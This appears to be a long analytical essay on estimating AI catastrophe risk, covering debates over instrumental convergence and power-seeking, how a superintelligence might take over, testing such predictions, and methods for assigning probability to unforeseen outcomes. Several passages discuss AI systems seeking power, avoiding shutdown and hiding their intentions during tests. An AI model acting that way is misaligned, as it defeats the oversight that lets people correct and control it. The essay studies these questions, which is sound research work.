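In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that this gap is hard to close. Money would help him achieve many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Anyone who argues that AI will cause a catastrophe has to show that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, and would accept that result to achieve their goals.

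Thorstad also shows that the result depends heavily on how a modeller divides the world into states. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent only counts sheep. It can move freely between these states but never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that entering it is optimal for most shuffled rewards. If real agents behaved like this, engineers could make them safe by offering them Dreamland. But if a sophisticated agent would notice that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, we can infer little about its behaviour from the number of states, and the argument about shutdown loses its support too. Relative reachability, the penalty for side effects, has a similar weakness.

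We also can't tell from shuffled rewards what goals an AI will actually have. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers would make him a mugger, but this doesn't show that he nearly became one, because his upbringing didn't assign the numbers at random. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this point, writing that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but that it may be hard to find one that doesn't favour harmful power-seeking.

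Gallow assumes, for the sake of argument, that an AI's desires are a random draw from all possible desires. On that assumption, a rational AI facing a one-off choice between two acts is equally likely to prefer either. If the only options were to seize a power station or leave it alone, we would have no reason to expect one more than the other. An AI that wanted only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would have a reason to leave the station alone, because seizing it would delay the milk.

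With three or more options, there is a mild bias towards acts that leave less to chance. The value to the agent of an act with one certain outcome is a single random draw, which may be very high or very low. The value of an act with several possible outcomes is an average of several draws, and averages are less extreme. The best option in a set tends to be an extreme one, so the certain act is more likely to come first (and more likely to come last). Assuming the values follow a bell curve, Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of its outcomes. This is 1 for a certain outcome, about 0.71 for a fair coin toss, and 0.5 for four equally likely outcomes. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the three acts have chances of 38%, 33% and 29% of coming first, compared with a third each if there were no bias.

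Gallow finds two other biases, towards keeping one's desires and towards acts that allow more choices later, but none towards survival, better thinking, technology or resources as such. The biases can conflict, since an act that allows more choices later may leave more to chance. In an online discussion, Gallow admitted having no idea which bias would be stronger in the case under debate. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, disputes the bias towards keeping one's desires. It argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

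Defenders of instrumental convergence reply that single acts are the wrong things to compare. Even if any two complete plans are equally likely to be better, nearly all of the best plans might begin with improving technology, so a rational agent would probably begin there. This reply seems right, and Gallow concedes part of it by describing a bias towards later choices. But it depends on the agent facing a long series of decisions in which technology opens up most of the good plans.

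The dispute matters less if AI systems don't have random desires. Bales and colleagues point out that human intentions, training methods and technical limits will constrain these systems' goals, so a result about most possible goals may not hold for the actual ones. This weakens both Gallow's reassurance and the case for alarm. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes a middle position, finding some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal but arguing that ranking an agent's options by power often requires knowing its ultimate goals. The claim is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, presumably because almost any goal is easier to achieve with control over everything. If so, it would help most in predicting what a superintelligence close to taking over would do, and much less in predicting the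 behavior of earlier systems.

### Hidden information, material and chaos

Chess has fixed rules, and both players can see the whole board. In the wider world, an AI would lack information, and accidents would disrupt its plans. One reply is that an open setting gives the more capable side more ways to win, as when an army loses to a weapon it has never heard of. This is a good reason to expect unfamiliar methods, but it doesn't make success as certain as in chess, where a long record of games shows how strong the program is.

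Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that discussions of superintelligence still rely on toy models and rules of thumb, and that people disagree about the risk partly because they differ in how readily they accept such reasoning. Early in the twentieth century, the scientists Arrhenius and Ångström reached opposite conclusions about whether human activity could warm the climate because they believed different toy models. Satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s. Nielsen takes the risk from superintelligence very seriously, but notes that forecasters face a problem climate scientists don't, because a superintelligence might act decisively in a way nobody could predict. The chess comparison is also a toy model, and although it shows that people can know a result without knowing the steps, it doesn't show how often they will be in that position.

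A more skilled player can also lose to an opponent with a large enough material advantage. If Stockfish started without its queen and both rooks, a competent club player should beat it. Humanity would start with nearly all the factories, power stations and armies, while an AI would have only what people had given it or it could acquire.

The usual reply is that the advantage might not last. Bales and colleagues note that people can copy software cheaply, so there could soon be a great many capable AI systems, and that armies might voluntarily let AI control their drones. Barnett and colleagues expect a long intermediate period in which AI systems are like Microsoft, hard to shut down but unable to take over the world. They think people will notice and correct problems during this period. Whichever side is right, a prediction that an AI would win is incomplete unless it states what the AI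 controls at the start.

Chaos limits steering however capable the agent is. An essay from AI Impacts works this out for a simplified pinball table, on which a ball bounces between three round disks without friction. If the player's aim is slightly off, the ball hits the curved edge of a disk at a slightly different angle, and the error grows as the ball travels to the next disk. If each disk has radius R and the gap between disks is L, each bounce multiplies the error by at least 2L/R. With a radius of 2 cm and a gap of 5 cm, this factor is 5, so after N bounces:

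error ≥ 5ᴺ × initial error

An initial error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to about 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next one. Making the aim a thousand times more accurate extends the prediction by only about four bounces. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from reducing the error much below the width of an atom, because fixing the ball's position more exactly makes its velocity less certain.

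Yet some people are much better at pinball than others. According to the essay, professionals catch the ball with the flippers and send it up a ramp that returns it to them, so it rarely enters the chaotic part of the table. A farmer can build a barn without knowing which days it will rain next summer. A superintelligence might likewise avoid plans that depend on unpredictable events, and correct its course when something goes wrong. Chaos therefore counts against predictions that need one exact chain of events over many years much more than it counts against predictions of a result that an agent could reach by many routes.

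### Can anything refute the prediction?

Barnett and colleagues, who work at the AI company Mechanize, object that Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is unfalsifiable. They expect a theory about today's training methods to make testable predictions about systems that exist before a superintelligence does, though they accept that it would be unreasonable to ask for evidence from a hostile superintelligence. In their view, Yudkowsky and Soares treat friendly behaviour as possible role-play and harmful behaviour as evidence of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone, which is possible but shouldn't be believed without specific evidence.

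A prediction can be testable even if it leaves out the steps. "Stockfish will beat you" includes no moves, but a single game could refute it. The prediction about a superintelligence is hard to test because we can't safely run the equivalent of that game, and because nobody has specified the superintelligence's goal. This makes the objection stronger against confident claims about what an unknown goal will lead to than against Vingean uncertainty itself.

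Defenders also reply that whether a prediction is testable depends on the rival prediction. Suppose two passengers in a leaking boat disagree about whether it will sink before it reaches the harbour. Both expect the water to rise, so rising water refutes neither, though it would refute a third passenger who denied that there was a leak. Similarly, people who warned of catastrophe made predictions that could be tested against the views that general AI was impossible in our lifetimes, or would be a tool and not an agent. There is no decisive test yet between their prediction and that of someone who expected the same technology but a better outcome. This is a fair reply to the charge of bad method, but it does not support a high probability of catastrophe, because the evidence so far would fit the optimist's prediction equally well.

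Another reply is that good behaviour from weak systems is little evidence of how the first system that could successfully resist correction will behave. Barnett and colleagues doubt that there will be such a sharp boundary, and point to how much more controllable language models became between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Each generation provides some evidence about the next if capability grows slowly, but when people most need that evidence, it may be a poor guide if capability has jumped.

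Researchers could test the inference now by giving AI agents of increasing ability the same stated goal in a complicated setting, such as a simulated company with competitors. People would predict each agent's next action and its final result. If the inference extends beyond board games, people should get worse at predicting the actions and better at predicting the results as the agents improve. It would count against the inference if more capable agents' results were no easier to predict, or if a small handicap in money or information regularly cancelled out a large gap in ability. A single defeat would prove little, since strong players sometimes lose.

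Instrumental convergence needs a different test, in which capable agents receive many unrelated goals and easy opportunities to gain resources or avoid shutdown. If most of them understood that these steps would help and still didn't take them, that would be evidence against the thesis for systems trained in that way. A defender of the thesis could reply that the agents were hiding their intentions until after the test. That might be true, but unless they said beforehand what evidence would count against this explanation, they could use it to dismiss any such result.

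## Giving probability to what no one has thought of

Someone who estimates total risk by adding up the chances of an engineered plague, a war and a hostile takeover by an AI system has in effect given every other risk a probability of zero. Adding a catch-all, "something that is not on this list", corrects this only if they give it a sensible probability, and experiments suggest that people tend to set that probability too low.

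### Why a car won't start

Engineers draw fault trees to work out how a complicated system could fail. The failure goes at the top, the main groups of causes branch off below it, and each branch divides into more specific causes. If the tree omits a branch, readers can still allow for it by assigning a higher probability to a branch labelled "all other problems". *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether readers do this.

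They chose a familiar failure, a car that won't start, and drew trees with four to eight branches. The seven branches of one tree were the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 failures and divided them among the branches. Other participants did the same with a version of the tree that left out the starting system, the ignition, and vandalism.

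On the shortened tree, a car with a faulty ignition belongs under "all other problems". Students who saw the full tree put about 8% of failures under that heading and 39% under the three branches missing from the shortened tree. Students who saw the shortened tree should therefore have put about 47% under "all other problems", but they put 14%. They assigned the other 33 points to the battery, the fuel system and the engine, which seemed more troublesome only because the tree listed fewer alternatives. Garage mechanics did better, but their figure for "all other problems" was still only about half of what it should have been.

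Later researchers found the same bias. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* compared experts with laymen and found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate but still didn't move the full share of the omitted causes to the last heading. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations: people may fail to think of the missing causes, be unsure whether a cause belongs under "all other problems" or under a branch they can see, or trust, often reasonably, that the person who drew the tree included everything important.

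These explanations matter for anyone who publishes a list of AI risks, because a warning that the list is incomplete might help if readers trust it too much, but will probably do little if they can't think of what is missing. An organisation could test its own risk assessors by giving half of them a full list and the other half a list with several known risks removed, then comparing the probabilities the two groups give to "other".

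This test works only for risks that somebody already knows about. Everyone in the 1978 experiment had presumably heard of ignition trouble, and the researchers could calculate the right answer because they had the full tree. Since nobody has the full tree for advanced AI, the experiments give us reason to suspect that our catch-all is too small, but we can't use them to work out how much to add.

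Splitting the catch-all into several headings, such as "unlisted accidents" and "unlisted misuse", would probably raise its total probability. Fischhoff and colleagues found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two branches. But this effect doesn't depend on how many causes are missing, so splitting could easily make the total too high.

### Counting the ways to survive

Another way to avoid forgetting a branch is to build the list from yes-or-no questions, so that every possibility falls on one side or the other. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, do this for events in which AI kills all or almost all humans. They ask whether the event resulted from an intent to kill and, if so, whether that intent belonged to a state, another institution, an individual or an AI system. Events without such an intent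 make up a fifth pathway. *TASRA* (2023) covers harms to society more broadly, using a decision tree to sort them into six types, most of which are distinguished by what the technology's creators intended.

A weapon that nobody has conceived of would still fall under one of Critch and Tsimerman's five pathways. But this kind of completeness is easy to achieve, and it doesn't help anyone judge how likely the weapon is. In the same way, the category "war" already covered nuclear winter for the forecaster of 1700, but gave no help in estimating its probability.

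Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, reverse the list and count the ways in which humanity could survive. They start from an argument with two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. We survive if either premise is false, and they describe two ways for each to fail:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI systems from becoming extremely powerful.
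- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make them so.
- Alignment: powerful AI systems emerge, but their goals prevent them from destroying us.
- Oversight: some systems have the goal of destroying us, but we reliably detect and disable them.

Cappelen and colleagues use "destroy" to mean extinction, a drastic fall in population over thousands of years, or a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They deliberately don't consider how AI would cause any of these, so their method can produce a probability for a catastrophe whose mechanism nobody can describe.

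Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. If s₁ to s₄ are the chances that each story succeeds, given that the earlier ones have failed, then:

P(destruction) = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × (1 − s₃) × (1 − s₄)

Cappelen and colleagues work this out for several imaginary people:

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
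| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Disagreements grow quickly when people multiply. The strong optimist thinks each story nine times as likely to succeed as the pessimist does, and the pessimist ends up thinking destruction 6,561 times as likely. Even one hesitant person can get a wide range. Someone who gives each story a chance between 5% and 25% should conclude that the risk lies between about 32% and 81%. (The preprint has 24% for the lower figure, but 0.75⁴ is 0.32.)

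Cappelen and colleagues still conclude from these numbers that the chance of destruction is significant, say at least 5%. If someone is 80% confident that AI will never become extremely powerful, she must also be at least 75% confident in alignment or oversight to keep that chance below 5%. They doubt that anybody is entitled to be confident in all four stories, because each faces its own difficulties. For example, a ban would have to hold everywhere for thousands of years, and oversight would have to be almost perfect because small risks accumulate.

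The four stories leave out some ways to survive. Several hostile AI systems might hold one another in check, or God, aliens or the makers of a simulation might intervene. People might also merge with AI, though it would be unclear whether they had survived. Cappelen and colleagues treat most of these as unusual kinds of alignment or oversight, and suggest that anyone who isn't satisfied with that could add an option for "other survival stories". If that option had a 20% chance of saving us after the other four had failed, the moderate optimist's figure would fall from 6.25% to 5%.

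So the bias from the fault-tree experiments could push an estimate either way. People working from a list of disasters will underestimate the risk if they neglect causes missing from it, while those working from a list of survival stories will overestimate the risk if they neglect unlisted rescues. Someone with time for both could make a separate estimate from each list, without consulting the first while making the second. A large gap between the estimates would suggest that at least one list was missing something important.

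Critics have focused on the method's starting point. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, a reply in the same journal, describes the method as a reversal of the usual one, because it assumes that powerful AI will destroy us and then looks for what might save us. The multiplication doesn't require this assumption, since someone who thinks powerful AI would be harmless by default can give alignment a high probability. But the framing shifts the burden of proof to people who doubt the risk, as Cappelen and colleagues intend. It also encourages readers to judge each story by how hard it would be to bring about, although AI systems could turn out to be harmless without anyone's effort.

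### A number for the catch-all

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 6. He gives unforeseen risks from human activity a 1 in 30 chance of causing one, the same as engineered pandemics and about thirty times the chance for nuclear war (1 in 1,000). He gives 1 in 10 to AI that doesn't share human values and 1 in 50 to other risks of human origin. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) describes Ord's probabilities as "very approximate".

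Ord avoids the students' mistake, because his catch-all is among his largest entries. But an AI catastrophe of a kind nobody has imagined would mostly count towards his 1 in 10 for AI, not the 1 in 30 for his catch-all, just as nuclear winter would have counted as a war. Estimating how much of the risk from AI is beyond our concepts would require a second catch-all inside the AI heading.

A catch-all also affects a decision only if how good or bad it would be could depend on which option we choose. Robert Bordley notes in *A Bayesian Variant of Shafer's Commonalities for Modelling Unforeseen Events* (1993) that analysts often assume an unforeseen event would be equally bad under every option, which lets them leave it out of the comparison. He objects that an unforeseen event might resemble a foreseen one in almost every way that matters. He proposes ranking the characteristics of events by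 importance, matching the unforeseen event to the foreseen ones that share as many of the top characteristics as possible, and averaging the values of those matches.

This in effect divides the probability of the catch-all among the listed outcomes. Suppose a town council gives 0.4 to a plague, 0.4 to a flood and 0.2 to some unforeseen disaster. It thinks half of the unforeseen disasters would resemble a plague, because they would kill people and leave buildings standing, and the other half would resemble a plague and a flood equally. It should then plan as if a plague had a probability of 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.55 and a flood 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.45. The method seems sensible for outcomes that are unfamiliar only in their causes. If an event resembled nothing on the list, Bordley would go back to assuming that it was equally bad whatever the council did, so the strangest outcomes would again have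 no effect on the decision.

Many philosophers think nobody can justify any figure for the catch-all. Wesley Salmon wrote of its "utter intractability", and de Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* quotes several others who agree. An ordinary hypothesis comes with a theory that helps us judge how probable it is. We can ask how often viruses jump between species, or how many countries have nuclear weapons. The catch-all has no such theory, so it's hard to say what evidence should have moved Ord from 1 in 30 to 1 in 20.

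Past surprises might be evidence of this kind. The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin argue that people who have often become aware of new possibilities should infer that there are more to come. To turn this into a probability, we need a rule for calculating the chance of another surprise from past ones.

### A rule for novelty

A naturalist who catches one insect a day on an unexplored island can't give a probability to catching a species she has no concept of. She can still give one to "tomorrow's insect will be of a new species", or to "the insects I catch on the third and fifth days will be of the same species". In *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, Schipper (2022) describes such statements as being about objects "stripped of their concepts". These statements identify each kind of object only by when it first appeared.

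If the naturalist's beliefs meet certain conditions, the chance that the next object is new depends only on how many objects she has seen and how many of them were new at the time:

P(new) = (α × K + θ) / (T + θ)

T is the number of observations, and K is the number that were new when she made them. The chance that the next object is of a kind she has already seen n times is:

P(known kind) = (n − α) / (T + θ)

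The number θ reflects how much novelty she expected at the start, and α, which is at least 0 and less than 1, reflects how much each new discovery makes her expect another.

Schipper explains the rule with an imaginary urn. It starts with one black ball of weight θ, which stands for novelty. The naturalist is more likely to draw heavier balls. When she draws a coloured ball, she puts it back with another of the same colour, so common species come to seem more likely. When she draws the black ball, she puts it back with a ball of a new colour, of weight 1 − α, and an extra black ball of weight α.

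Mathematicians developed the rule in stages. Augustus De Morgan's version of 1838, probably the oldest, sets α to 0 and θ to 1, so the chance of novelty is 1/(T + 1). Warren Ewens, who studied genetic mutations, allowed other values of θ in 1972. Jim Pitman and Sandy Zabell added α in the 1990s. Suppose a laboratory has recorded 20 serious failures of its AI systems. The table gives the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind, depending on how many of the 20 were new when they happened:

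| Rule | α | θ | 2 of 20 were new | 8 of 20 were new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Morgan | 0 | 1 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Ewens | 0 | 5 | 20% | 20% |
| Pitman and Zabell | 0.3 | 1 | 7.6% | 16.2% |
| Pitman and Zabell | 0.3 | 5 | 22.4% | 29.6% |

With 8 new kinds and θ at 1, for example, an α of 0 gives 1/21, or 4.8%, and an α of 0.3 gives (0.3 × 8 + 1)/21 = 3.4/21, or 16.2%. De Morgan's and Ewens's formulas don't take the number of surprises into account, which seems wrong for a laboratory that has been surprised 8 times in 20, so its engineers would presumably want α above 0.

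But they would still have to choose α and θ, and the table shows how much depends on the choice. Schipper proves that we can work out both numbers from the bets a person is willing to make, so they describe her beliefs rather than the insects or the failures. The rule is therefore useful for checking whether her beliefs about novelty are consistent. It only partly answers Salmon's objection, because she now has two numbers she can't justify instead of one. With a long record, she could at least check which value of α would have best predicted past surprises.

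Somebody also has to decide whether two objects are of the same kind. If one engineer counts every failure in which an AI system deceived its users as a single kind, and another distinguishes six kinds of deception, they will get different values of K from the same 20 failures. The naturalist has this problem too, but to a lesser degree, because most insects breed only with their own species. So the rule, like empowerment, doesn't need names for future kinds, but it still depends on somebody's ontology.

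### When the past stops being a guide

One condition behind the rule is exchangeability, which means roughly that the order of the observations doesn't matter. The naturalist's first three days are an example, with α at 0.3 and θ at 1. The first insect is always new. If the second is of the same species and the third is new, the sequence has a probability of 0.35 × 0.433, or about 0.152. If the second is new and the third is of the same species as the second, the probability is 0.65 × 0.233, which is also about 0.152. In both cases she has caught two insects of one species and one of another, so someone who accepts exchangeability should consider the two sequences equally likely.

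According to Schipper, this might be justified if each observation comes about in a similar way, for example if an agency follows the same procedure every time it funds a new line of research. It would not be justified if the naturalist caught 20 insects in a meadow and then dropped her net into the sea. De Morgan's rule would still give her a 4.8% chance of finding something new, when she should be almost certain of it.

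The arrival of AI systems far more capable than people might be a change of this kind. Nearly everything in our record of discoveries and disasters came from humans, so a rule that treats the next discovery as one more draw from the same urn might badly underestimate how new it will be. Restarting the count doesn't help, because the first object in an empty record is new by definition, and the formula just gives θ/θ, or 100%.

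Even if exchangeability holds, faster research makes a novelty more likely within a given time. With De Morgan's rule and 20 past observations, the chance that the next 20 bring nothing new is 20/21 × 21/22 × … × 39/40 = 20/40, or 50%. The chance that the next 180 bring nothing new is 20/200, or 10%. If AI let a laboratory make 180 observations in the time it once needed for 20, the chance of at least one novelty in that time would rise from 50% to 90%.

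These figures estimate the chance that something new will appear, whether or not it is harmful. Penicillin and the atomic bomb, for example, were both new. Nick Bostrom also compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, but he worries about a ball that would destroy the civilisation that drew it. To estimate that risk, we would have to multiply the chance of novelty by the share of new things that are catastrophic, but no one has a record of civilisation-ending inventions from which to calculate that share.

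### Revising probabilities when a possibility turns up

Eventually someone thinks of a possibility that was missing from the list, and the old probabilities have to change. In Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, a person is deciding whether to go to her local cinema, which shows one foreign film each evening. She expects tonight's film to be French or German, and a thriller or a comedy. Then she realises that the language might be easy or difficult for her to follow. This is refinement, because it splits "French thriller" into an easy French thriller and a difficult one. If she realises instead that the film might be a drama, this is expansion, because she had not considered dramas before.

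The usual rule for learning, conditionalisation, doesn't cover either case. It says how to change our probabilities when we find out that something we had already considered is true. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a further rule in 2013, which they called reverse Bayesianism. If A and B are incompatible possibilities that the person had already considered, their ratio should stay the same:

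P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

P stands for a person's probabilities before her awareness grows, and P⁺ for her probabilities afterwards. If she thought the film was twice as likely to be German as French, she should still think so after it occurs to her that it might be a drama.

Suppose she gives 0.5 to a thriller, 0.3 to a comedy and 0.2 to a catch-all, "some other genre". She then thinks of dramas and decides that they deserve 0.20. To make room, she can multiply each of the old entries by 0.8. Alternatively, she can leave the thriller and the comedy alone and take the drama out of the catch-all, in which case it can't have more than 0.2:

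| | Before | Everything shrinks | Only the catch-all shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thriller | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Comedy | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Drama | – | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Some other genre | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Both revisions satisfy reverse Bayesianism, because the ratio of thriller to comedy is 5 to 3 in every column. The rule doesn't determine how much probability the drama should get or where that probability should come from. It applies only to basic propositions, and the catch-all contains a "not", so the catch-all doesn't have to shrink in proportion. The three rules for novelty also satisfy reverse Bayesianism, since the relative chances of the species the naturalist already knew stay the same when she catches a new one.

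Steele and Stefánsson argue that reverse Bayesianism isn't a general requirement of rationality. In one of their counterexamples, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He becomes convinced that the two are having an affair rather than just being good friends. Then somebody suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which had not occurred to him. The suggestion adds a possibility and also gives him an innocent explanation for what he saw, so he should now think an affair less likely, compared with a friendship, than he did before.

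Their other counterexample uses the cinema and involves refinement. When the woman realises that the film's language might be easy or difficult, she remembers that the cinema's owner is rather simple-minded and would probably choose a film with easy language. She associates easy language with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely relative to a comedy than it did before.

A defender of the rule can reply that each example combines two steps. The woman first becomes aware of a new distinction, which should leave the old ratios unchanged, and then uses what she knows about the owner to update them in the ordinary way. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that we can separate these steps in general, because the woman learned nothing new about the owner. The new idea changed how the propositions she believed related to one another, so Steele and Stefánsson think it is impossible to say which of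 her beliefs the idea should leave unchanged.

Evan Piermont, an economist, builds the two steps into a rule called extended Bayesianism. In the example from Piermont (2021), in *Unforeseen Evidence*, a patient knows that he has disease A, B or C, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. His doctor calls to say that disease C has two variants, C1 and C2, and that the tests have ruled out C2. The patient first splits the probability of C between the variants, say equally. He then removes the 1/8 that belonged to C2 and divides what is left by 7/8:

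- A: 1/2 ÷ 7/8 = 4/7
- B: 1/4 ÷ 7/8 = 2/7
- C1: 1/8 ÷ 7/8 = 1/7

A is still twice as likely as B, because the news didn't count against either. But C has become less likely compared with both, which extended Bayesianism allows because the doctor ruled out part of C. The rule doesn't determine how to split C's probability between its variants, so the patient would have ended up with different probabilities if he had thought C2 much more common than C1.

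This freedom grows as the news becomes less related to what the person had in mind. Piermont shows that if a discovery neither contains nor rules out any of the old possibilities as a whole, the rule barely restricts the new probabilities, except that whatever had zero probability must keep it. He compares such a discovery to a paradigm shift. If a physician in 1700 had learned about bacteria, he might have had to reconsider every diagnosis he had made, and a rule about fixed ratios would not have helped him do it. Outcomes beyond our present concepts are likely to be of this kind, so the rules for revision will probably help least with them.

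Becker and colleagues tested reverse Bayesianism in 2022, in two experiments where participants encountered an event they had no reason to foresee. The participants' revised beliefs did not systematically depart from the rule. But before the event, they seemed to give little or no probability to anything unknown happening.

### Whether to have a catch-all at all

Philosophers who find the catch-all intractable have suggested doing without it. Shimony and Salmon would calculate probabilities only among the hypotheses someone is seriously considering. Steele and Stefánsson also tie probabilities to what a person is aware of at the time. Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest giving the catch-all an indefinite probability or none at all. (A range of probabilities is another option, but it makes choosing between actions harder.)

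This works well for comparisons, because a scientist can say that one theory is three times as likely as another without saying anything about theories nobody has proposed. It works less well for a regulator who has to decide whether the total risk from an AI system is below 1%. If the developer reports a risk of 0.5% provided that nothing unlisted happens, the regulator still doesn't know whether the total is below 1%.

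Chloé de Canson argues that ordinary Bayesianism can keep its catch-all. In her example, someone who has never heard of short stories receives a wrapped book and wonders whether it is a novel or a collection of poems. On the orthodox view, learning about short stories doesn't add to the set of possibilities, even if it seems to, because that set represents what is necessarily true, and necessary truths don't change when somebody learns a new word. The possibility that the book was a collection of short stories was always part of the catch-all, "neither a novel nor poems", and de Canson holds that he can now distinguish it from the rest. On her view all growth in awareness is refinement, including what Steele and Stefánsson call expansion.

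If someone objects that nobody can justify a probability for the catch-all, an orthodox Bayesian can reply that her theory doesn't require a justification. As de Canson defines it, orthodoxy requires only that a person's probabilities obey the laws of probability and that she update them by conditionalisation. Someone who gives the catch-all 0.2 breaks neither rule, even if she can't explain why she didn't choose 0.1. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it won't satisfy the regulator, because a developer who gives the catch-all one chance in a billion also breaks neither rule.

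Still, de Canson's view makes it easier to notice when a catch-all is too small. If new possibilities always take their probability from the catch-all, together they can't receive more than it contained. The woman at the cinema gave "some other genre" 0.2, so if she now gives drama 0.2, she has nothing left for documentaries, musicals or any genre she hasn't heard of. If she thinks drama deserves that much and there may well be other genres, she should conclude that 0.2 was too low from the start.

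## Checking forecasts against the record

To estimate how large a catch-all category should be, we can count the events that fell outside every category in old forecasts. The rules for novelty need this kind of count. Researchers have scored several large collections of long-range forecasts, but mostly by how many predictions came true. We can't learn from a 45% hit rate why the other 55% of predictions failed. Expecting robots on Mars too soon is a different mistake from having no concept of a nuclear winter, and only the second is evidence about outcomes beyond our concepts.

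### Sorting the misses

A forecaster has misjudged a number if she had a heading for what happened but got its date, size, price or likelihood wrong. She lacked a concept if she had no such heading and could not have written one. Someone sorting misses can take them one at a time:

1. Write down in one sentence what happened, or what failed to happen.
2. Look for a heading about the same thing in the forecast. If there is one, the forecaster misjudged a number.
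3. If there isn't, replace every word that came into use after the forecast with words she would have known.
4. Imagine showing the new sentence to a well-read person of her time. If he could follow it at once, she overlooked a combination of ideas she already had. If he would need lessons first, she lacked a concept.

The heading in step 2 has to be narrow enough to affect what somebody would do. Otherwise "war" would count as a heading for nuclear winter, and nearly every miss would look like a misjudged number. It helps if two people sort the same misses separately, because they will tend to disagree where a heading is too broad.

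The table applies the procedure to four predictions that failed and two events that a forecaster in 1967 might have left out:

| Prediction or omission | What happened | Kind of miss |
|---|---|---|
| People will hibernate for months or years by 2000 | Nobody does | Misjudged number |
| Miners will use nuclear explosives by 2000 | The idea did not catch on | Misjudged number |
| Road vehicles will travel a foot or two above the ground by 2014 | They still have wheels | Misjudged number |
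| Robot explorers will be all over Mars by 1983 | Only a few had landed | Misjudged number |
| Omitted: gases from spray cans thin the ozone layer | Chemists gave the warning in 1974 | Overlooked combination |
| Omitted: mad cow disease | Vets identified it in Britain in 1986 | Missing concept |

A chemist in 1967 knew about the ozone layer and the gases in spray cans, so one sentence would have been enough to explain that the gases could damage the layer. Mad cow disease would have been harder to explain because a misfolded protein spreads it, and most biologists then assumed that anything infectious must have genes. (J. S. Griffith suggested that year that a protein might spread a disease by itself.) Even so, a forecaster could have described the disease by its effects, as "an illness that passes from cattle to people and destroys the brain".

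In all four failed predictions, the forecasters misjudged a number. This is almost inevitable, because anyone who predicts a thing must already have some concept of it. The main exception is a prediction made in terms that people later abandon, such as one about the bodily humours. Missing concepts therefore show up among the events that forecasters left out, which the main studies did not count.

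### What the studies scored

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to judge the list. Muehlhauser (2016) explains the scoring in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*. The experts graded each item from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), and about 45% of the items counted as accurate, with an average grade of 2 (a good prediction that had come true) or lower. Cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business were among the best forecasts, and human hibernation was among the worst.

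About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with fewer than half in each of the other fields. *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), an essay by the economist John Kay, notes that someone who extended the trends of 1966 would have greatly overestimated change in materials, transport, medicines and ways of life, and underestimated it only in electronics.

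Kahn and Wiener were also too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser thinks this means they expected about that share to come true, and he supports his reading with their second list, of 25 "less likely" items. They gave these items even odds, "give or take a factor of five", which allows a probability of up to 83%. Each of the 100 items on the main list should therefore have had a probability above 83%, almost twice the share that came true.

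Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, got a much better result. They took 81 predictions about military technology in 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, one of them a novel by a US Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists graded the predictions in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A prediction counted as entirely true if a fully tested system existed anywhere in the world by 2020, or if one was on sale or in use. The average grade was 0.76. Predictions about information, such as sensors and command systems, averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection.

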